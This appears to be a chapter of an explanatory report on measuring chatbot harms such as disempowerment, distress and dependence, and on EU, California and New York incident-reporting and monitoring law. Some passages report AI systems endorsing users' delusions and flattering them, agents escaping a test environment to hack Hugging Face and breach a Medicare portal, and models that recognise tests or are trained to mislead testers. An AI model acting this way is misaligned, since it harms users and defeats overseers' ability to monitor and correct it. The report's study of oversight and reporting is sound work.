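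Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher than the measured ones, because many people who regret following Claude's advice won't return to tell it so. That is plausible, but classification errors could also make the measured rates too high, since people say "You've opened my eyes" after good advice as well as bad.

To give a sense of scale, the researchers imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rate for severe reality distortion potential, this gives

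100,000,000 × 0.076% = 76,000 conversations a day

The calculation assumes that the chatbot's users and answers resemble Claude's in December 2025, and that Opus's ratings are right on average. It also counts conversations, not people, so someone who has five such conversations in a day counts five times.

### An increase with several possible causes

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues studied longer-term changes using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

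The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Personal topics became more common, which explains part of the increase, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

The people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about Claude's mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 50 conversations are now among 750, and their share rises from 5% to 6.7% even though their number hasn't changed. Anthropic could avoid this problem by analysing a random sample of ordinary conversations every month and keeping only the totals.

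### Users liked these conversations

Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had written. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

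A company that trained a model directly on such ratings could make it more disempowering, much as OpenAI's use of ratings may have made ChatGPT more flattering. Developers often first train a preference model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The preference model then picked the best answer from increasingly large batches. If it favoured disempowering answers, it should have picked them more often as the batches grew.

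These answers won about as often as before. The preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged them, whereas the raw ratings might have encouraged them. The result is approximate because the model that classified the answers was inconsistent. It sometimes classified the same advice differently when Claude had added "but you know best".

Sharma and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why users prefer these conversations. One is that training on immediate approval is flawed, because people approve of answers that turn out badly for them. The other is that many people have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. The first explanation strengthens the case for asking users again later. If the second is right, a chatbot that always handed the decision back could be refusing something the user sincerely wanted. Patients often defer to doctors, and the researchers don't regard deference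 as harmful in itself. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they don't record what users would have thought of a different answer.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
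|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. The categories overlap, so their percentages can't be added together. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

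These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking ChatGPT and Claude, because OpenAI counted users over a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. Someone who has 20 conversations in a week and shows distress in one counts as one distressed user for OpenAI, but as one distressed conversation out of 20 in a study like Anthropic's. "Severe vulnerability" also covers a wider range of problems than any of OpenAI's categories.

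OpenAI warns that false alarms could distort its figures too, because these signs are so rare. It did not publish what share of its flags were wrong, so the figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

OpenAI used this work, along with advice from more than 170 clinicians, to train ChatGPT's updated GPT-5 model to recognise distress and direct people to help. It estimates that answers breaking its own rules in these areas then fell by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's found a smaller improvement, of 39% to 52%, and they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Its release process had not covered emotional reliance at the time of the flattering update.

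### What a trial adds

If people who talk to a chatbot for hours are lonelier than others, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may be more drawn to it. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by analyzing usage, but they can by running a trial that randomly assigns how participants use the chatbot.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with 981 people. Participants had to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions: text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss a set personal topic every day, a set impersonal topic every day, or anything they liked, which made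 nine groups in all. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

The differences between the groups were small. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, but these advantages faded with heavier use. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. The lower dependence is a little surprising, because one might expect personal conversations to create more attachment.

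The result about heavy use is more worrying but less certain. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less social at the end of the study, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so this comparison, like usage analysis, can't show that heavy use caused the difference. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the team's two preregistered research questions, which concern the type of voice and the type of conversation, not the amount of use.

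The adjustment for time also weakens the comparison between voice and text. People used the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, so the version they received affected how long they used it. When researchers compare only people who spent equal time, the groups are no longer purely random.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the changes. Sharma and colleagues cite two later trials, by Kirk and others and by Luettgau and others, that found no clear long-term benefit to well-being from sustained use of AI.

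A trial of 981 people is also too small to study rare crises. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, only one or two participants would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Companies need usage analysis to measure how common such crises are, and larger or more targeted trials to test whether a change to the chatbot prevents them.

### Studying AI use without a company's data

Researchers could count Grok's pictures because Grok posted them in public. Most chatbot conversations are private, but some other traces of AI use are public. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool lets an agent do something outside the chat, such as search a database, edit a file or send money.

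Stein used a language model to sort the tools into those that read information, those that analyse it and those that act on the world. Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Most tools that act were for medium-stakes jobs such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Stein tracked these in a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities.

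No AI company had to approve this study, and it covers agents built on many companies' models. It can also give early warning of new capabilities. For example, someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own chatbots.

However, a download shows that someone installed a tool, not that an agent used it. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the servers that supply the tools, and the data leave out built-in connections in products such as Claude.ai. The figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. They also don't cover what people asked for or how it affected them, so this method could not have found the users who regretted sending Claude's messages. It is better suited to deciding which kinds of agent a regulator should look at next.

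### Who should ask the questions?

When companies study their own users, they choose the questions and decide which answers to publish. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.5% were about elections or voting, about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke Anthropic's rules on election integrity. These figures are useful, but they are reassuring answers to a question Anthropic chose. If the percentages refer to the whole sample, 0.002% is about five conversations, too few for a reliable rate.

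Anthropic also published *Who's in Charge?*, which reports that the company's product sometimes endorsed delusions and that users liked this. Sharma and colleagues also released their classification instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis. The paper's publication counts against the suspicion that companies publish only flattering results, but outsiders still can't know which studies a company never ran or never released.

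In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups ask their own questions: a lab at Stanford University, a lab at the University of Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic ran their questions through Clio and gave them only the descriptions and counts. It could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. The groups were otherwise free to publish, even if the findings embarrassed the company.

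The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude tasks with serious consequences, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Anthropic says its partners pursued research it would not have thought of, which is a good reason to involve outside researchers.

Their independence still had limits. Anthropic chose outside groups it already knew, and its staff had the final say over which data to share. It altered or withheld groups of conversations making up 3% to 4% of each study's total, mainly because they described ways around its safeguards. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading results. That suspicion may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could check the answers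 against the conversations. The pilot also excluded business customers' data.

Wider access also increases the risk to privacy. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the results it planned to publish and asked them to try to identify a user within two weeks. They failed, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit left out the attack they had demonstrated. Anthropic considers it impractical to plant enough conversations in a random sample, especially without knowing the dates in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's details and have a motive to try.

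Anthropic is probably right that few people would go to so much trouble now. But its defence depends on the attack staying difficult, and somebody might make a great effort to learn about a politician's illness. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which would help but would also hide more rare behaviour. A stronger protection is differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness so that the published results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Tamkin and colleagues found this hard to apply to Clio's written descriptions, but it is easier to apply to counts. A company could therefore publish protected counts widely and share descriptions with fewer people.

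Anthropic is considering how to expand the programme. An independent panel could choose the researchers and their questions, which would address much of the complaint that companies study themselves. If several companies studied the same questions, outsiders could also compare chatbots, as long as each company counted users and conversations the same way.

Neither change would let researchers follow a person over time. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they could not see whether someone who asked for one message in March asked for every message by June. Anthropic's safeguards have a similar gap because they mostly work on single exchanges. But a record of everything a person told a chatbot over several months would reveal far more about them than any single conversation.

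The best way to study such changes is with people's permission. The OpenAI and MIT trial already combined participants' conversations with questionnaires about their lives. A longer study could do the same for volunteers who keep using their usual chatbot, and add the interviews that Sharma and colleagues recommend. The people most dependent on a chatbot might be the least willing to take part, so companies would have to show how the volunteers' conversations differ from those of other users.

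## Monitoring and incident reporting required by law

OpenAI and Anthropic studied their users voluntarily and chose which results to publish. A law can require companies to do such monitoring and to tell a regulator when something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind, but as of December 2026 most of them have no practical effect yet because the EU postponed them in July.

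### Duties that continue after release

The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, which are either standalone systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education or law enforcement, or parts of products such as medical devices. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

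| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify and reduce the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware that they may rely on it too much |
| 15 | Provider | If the system keeps learning, reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its later inputs |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation |
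| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases |

Under Article 9, misuse can be foreseeable if ordinary human behaviour could lead to it, even when it departs from the system's stated purpose. A provider therefore can't ignore a common user habit just because its manual forbids it. The provider must also revise its risk assessment as monitoring data come in.

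Article 14 mentions "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. But the article sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch, and being aware of the bias does little to prevent it. Drivers in the Autopilot study became inattentive even after an hour and a half of training.

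Article 15 deals with the problem in the urn model of policing, where a system's outputs become its data. It applies to systems that "continue to learn" after release. It is less clear whether that includes a system that the provider retrains yearly and releases as a new version, although the feedback loop would be the same.

Deployers of high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Support could matter most, because a recruiter who has to process 200 applications in a day may have the authority to overrule a ranking but no time to check it. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

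Article 72 of the Act requires "post-market monitoring". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* quotes the requirement that providers "actively and systematically" collect data, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources.

### What applies in December 2026

The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they moved the main high-risk duties, including Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the duties were postponed because the technical standards and national authorities were late and complying had become a heavier burden than expected.

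White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, so Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, though, they apply to almost nothing, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter.

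Systems on the market before the postponed date are also exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after that date. A hiring tool that a company sells today could therefore stay outside Articles 72 and 73 for years. This gives companies a reason to release systems before the date and avoid significant redesigns afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

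Some products will stay largely outside these duties even then. The Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars to the EU's separate car safety rules, so Article 73 would not cover a crash like the one in Key Largo.

A few relevant rules apply now, including the ban on nudification tools and the duties on general-purpose models. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. The July amendments softened this duty, so they no longer have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. The amendments also let companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias where this is strictly necessary, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but most companies are not required to look for bias.

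### Following a hiring tool through the rules

Suppose a company starts selling a hiring tool in January 2028, after the postponed duties begin. The tool ranks applicants and scores them lower for gaps in employment, which are more common among women. An employer uses it to choose 100 people to interview from every 1,000 applicants. Each 1,000 includes 400 women and 600 men, equally well qualified on average, but the tool puts only 20 women in its top 100.

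At first, recruiters also read lower-ranked applications and replace 16 of the men with women. A year later they have stopped reading past the top 100.

| | Women interviewed | Women's interview rate | Men's interview rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| First month | 36 | 9% | 10.7% |
| A year later | 20 | 5% | 13.3% |

The provider should have foreseen this before selling the tool. Article 9 requires the provider to consider that recruiters might stop checking, and Article 14 requires a design that makes checking practical. For example, the tool could mix some lower-ranked applications into the shortlist without showing their rank. If the tool also learns from who gets an interview, Article 15 applies, because women's share of the successful examples it learns from has fallen from 36% to 20%.

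Unlawful discrimination can count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. The definition covers a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The AI system can cause these directly or indirectly, so discrimination in hiring can qualify even if recruiters made the final choice.

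Now suppose that on 1 March 2029 someone at the employer compares the interview rates and realises what has happened. The employer must immediately tell the provider and the authorities. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the tool probably caused the problem, and no later than 15 days after it or the employer became aware, which is 16 March. Two other deadlines are shorter:

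- ten days if someone has died
- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which could include the same discrimination against applicants in several EU countries

The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. The provider must investigate and correct the problem, but it must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions late on a Sunday to reduce its flattery. A provider under Article 73 could still act that fast, but it would be wise to keep a copy of the old version.

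If the language model's developer had also built the hiring tool, the report would go to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, instead of to a national authority. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, the AI Act would require companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*.

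All of this depends on somebody comparing the rates, because the 15-day reporting period does not start if nobody becomes aware of the discrimination. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, recruiters see a plausible shortlist, and the provider may know whom the tool ranked highly but not whom the employer interviewed.

Some harms would go unreported even if everyone knew about them. Suppose a hiring tool treats men and women equally but is poor at recognising good applicants. As recruiters stop checking its results, more good applicants are rejected, and the recruiters gradually become worse at judging applications themselves. Nobody has died and no law protecting fundamental rights has been broken, so Article 73 doesn't require a report, however many employers use the tool.

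The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system for "potentially harmful patterns". A rule based on individual incidents is not well suited to detecting patterns. The US crash reporting rule is better suited, because carmakers must report a qualifying crash if driver assistance was on shortly beforehand, whether or not it caused the crash. A hiring rule could similarly require a report when one group's selection rate falls below a set fraction of another's, such as the four-fifths that US regulators have long used as a rule of thumb. The hiring tool would pass that test in the first month, when women's rate is 84% of men's, but fail it a year later, at 38%.

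### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Act does not classify ChatGPT and similar chatbots as high-risk systems just because many people confide in them. It has separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

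These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. About three weeks after that, the European Commission asked several companies about their safety practices, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. It sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay": two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers who follow the code also monitor their models after release.

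An early test of the reporting requirements came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack. Nobody was hurt, and the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The code covers such breaches more clearly, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

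The code also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, which could cover a chatbot trained to exploit vulnerable users. Ordinary flattery would be harder to bring under the reporting duty, because an update that makes millions of people slightly less willing to apologise does little harm in any one conversation.

### Incident reporting in California and New York

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has escaped a test, so the main American rules are state laws. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Governor Kathy Hochul thought New York's original bill was too vague, and amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency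 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Both laws define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

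California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set different deadlines for reporting incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred |
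| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 |

New York's reporting deadline can start running before a developer is certain that an incident occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal in Australia's Medicare system, the company took a month to tell the government and later admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

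However, a shorter deadline doesn't help if the incident isn't reportable. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the recent escapes has clearly met the definition in these laws, or in a similar Illinois law that also takes effect in January. Most of the harms in the earlier cases wouldn't meet it either. Sexualised pictures don't count, however many there are. A teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot probably wouldn't count, because no one had lost control of the model.

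The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes diffuse harm. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If bad advice from a chatbot cost a million people $2,000 each, the $2 billion total would not qualify, because no single incident would have caused it.

California's legislators wrote in the state's law that they wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. They added that smaller developers' models may become dangerous too, and that the state may then need another law. In New York, only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties for failing to report. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

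These requirements apply to only a few companies. They are a reasonable way to watch for catastrophes, but they provide almost no information about how AI affects people.

### Should more companies have to report?

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law covers too little. They write that the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to the danger from an AI agent, and that regulators should consider how independently the agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) that adapted its strategy as it spread.

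Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and run agents, because developers of open-weight models can't monitor how those models are used. They warn that investigations of incidents may be unreliable, because training can reward models for misleading the people who test them. They also call for common reporting standards, cheaper ways to file reports and strong rules on conflicts of interest, since a company that investigates its own product has an incentive to find little wrong.

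The main argument against such a wide duty is the work it would create. Suppose 50,000 businesses run AI agents and each files two reports a month. The regulator would receive 1.2 million reports a year. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take 300,000 hours, the work of about 180 full-time staff. Most reports would describe trivial errors, and a serious one could go unread among them. Small firms would also spend time on paperwork that large ones can give to a compliance department. The EU has just postponed its rules partly because of such burdens.

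This is a good argument against requiring everyone to report everything, but a weaker one against extending the duty to grave harms from smaller models. Deaths and serious break-ins are rare enough for a regulator to investigate each one, whatever the model's size. It would make more sense to require reports of serious harm from any company whose agents can spend money, run code or control equipment, and to collect less serious cases through a voluntary channel. Software could sort the voluntary reports, as Clio groups conversations.

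### Lessons from aviation and medicine

Aviation shows the value of a voluntary reporting channel. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after a misunderstanding about the approach, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

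In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots describe near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

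An engineer at an AI company who notices a near miss cannot report it to a neutral body that would warn rival companies without naming the source. California and New York keep incident reports out of public records, which may encourage candour, but the reports go to a government office that can pass them to other authorities.

Reporting systems in medicine can miss most of the harm they are meant to record. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that doctors and others typically failed to report 94% of side effects. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered there, mostly because staff didn't recognise the rest as something to report. Clear definitions and simple forms therefore matter as much as legal deadlines.

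Even a well-run reporting system has trouble detecting an increase in something that is already common. A doctor whose older patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame a painkiller. The danger of the painkiller Vioxx became clear from trials. In one that tested whether the drug prevented adenomas, Bresalier and colleagues (2005) found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years with Vioxx, against 0.78 with a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004.

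The hiring tool has the same problem, because most job applicants are rejected. Loneliness and overconfidence are also common without chatbots. Reports of harms like these can suggest what to study, but regulators need to compare groups to find out whether AI is responsible.

### NIST on monitoring deployed systems

Article 72 could require such comparisons, but companies have little established practice to follow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed the field in March 2026 in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The review drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few validated methods and no settled vocabulary.

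They divide monitoring into six kinds. Applied to the hiring tool, these would ask:

| Kind of monitoring | Question for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still rank applicants accurately? |
| Operational | Is it available and running reliably? |
| Human factors | Do recruiters understand and check its rankings? |
| Security | Can applicants manipulate it? |
| Compliance | Does it meet the rules on discrimination? |
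| Large-scale impacts | Is it good for applicants and workers in general? |

A provider can use ordinary software to check whether the tool is running. To find out whether recruiters still review the tool's rankings, it needs data from the employer and probably a test with planted errors.

Rao and colleagues name several gaps that also appeared in earlier cases. Companies share too little information about incidents, data and the components of their systems. They also struggle to detect "drift", a gradual change in how a system behaves, and to capture feedback loops between people and AI. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use. Open questions include how often to monitor, how much to automate, and how to avoid putting the burden on users.

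The publication lists problems without offering solutions, and it is not binding. It is also narrower than the final row of the table suggests, because it covers measurements of an AI system and its immediate surroundings, not wider social or economic trends. A provider that followed it might still miss an industry-wide decline in recruiters' skills.

The European Commission must publish more specific guidance for providers on monitoring plans, along with a template, by 2 September 2027. That is only three months before the duties on standalone systems begin. The Commission may miss this deadline, as it did with the Act's guidance on incident reporting. That guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft for comment on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A monitoring template that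 included how often people overrule a system, and how that rate changes over time, would address the main weakness in the hiring example.

### The gap in EU liability law

Reporting an incident to a regulator doesn't compensate the people harmed. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue for harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's failure to meet its duties had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

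A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data without proving that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses.

A woman whom the hiring tool ranked unfairly would therefore have to rely on other law. She could sue the employer under equality law, and if she presented facts that suggested discrimination, the employer would have to disprove it. To sue the provider, she would generally have to prove fault and causation under national rules. The evidence would be in the company's records, and she might not know that an AI system had ranked her. An applicant who lost out because of a poor but non-discriminatory ranking would have an even weaker case.

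Recent incidents have revived the debate. In the interview with Jahangir, Uuk said several members of the European Parliament see gaps in protection for people and businesses harmed by AI companies' experiments. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission has said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The Act lets regulators fine a company, but the fine goes to public funds, not to the business that an agent hacked.

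A new liability law could also make companies less willing to report, because their reports might become evidence against them. Aviation rules address this by protecting people who report near misses, but not those involved in accidents. The EU could similarly keep voluntary reports of near misses out of court, while giving people who have suffered harm access to the records they need to prove it.
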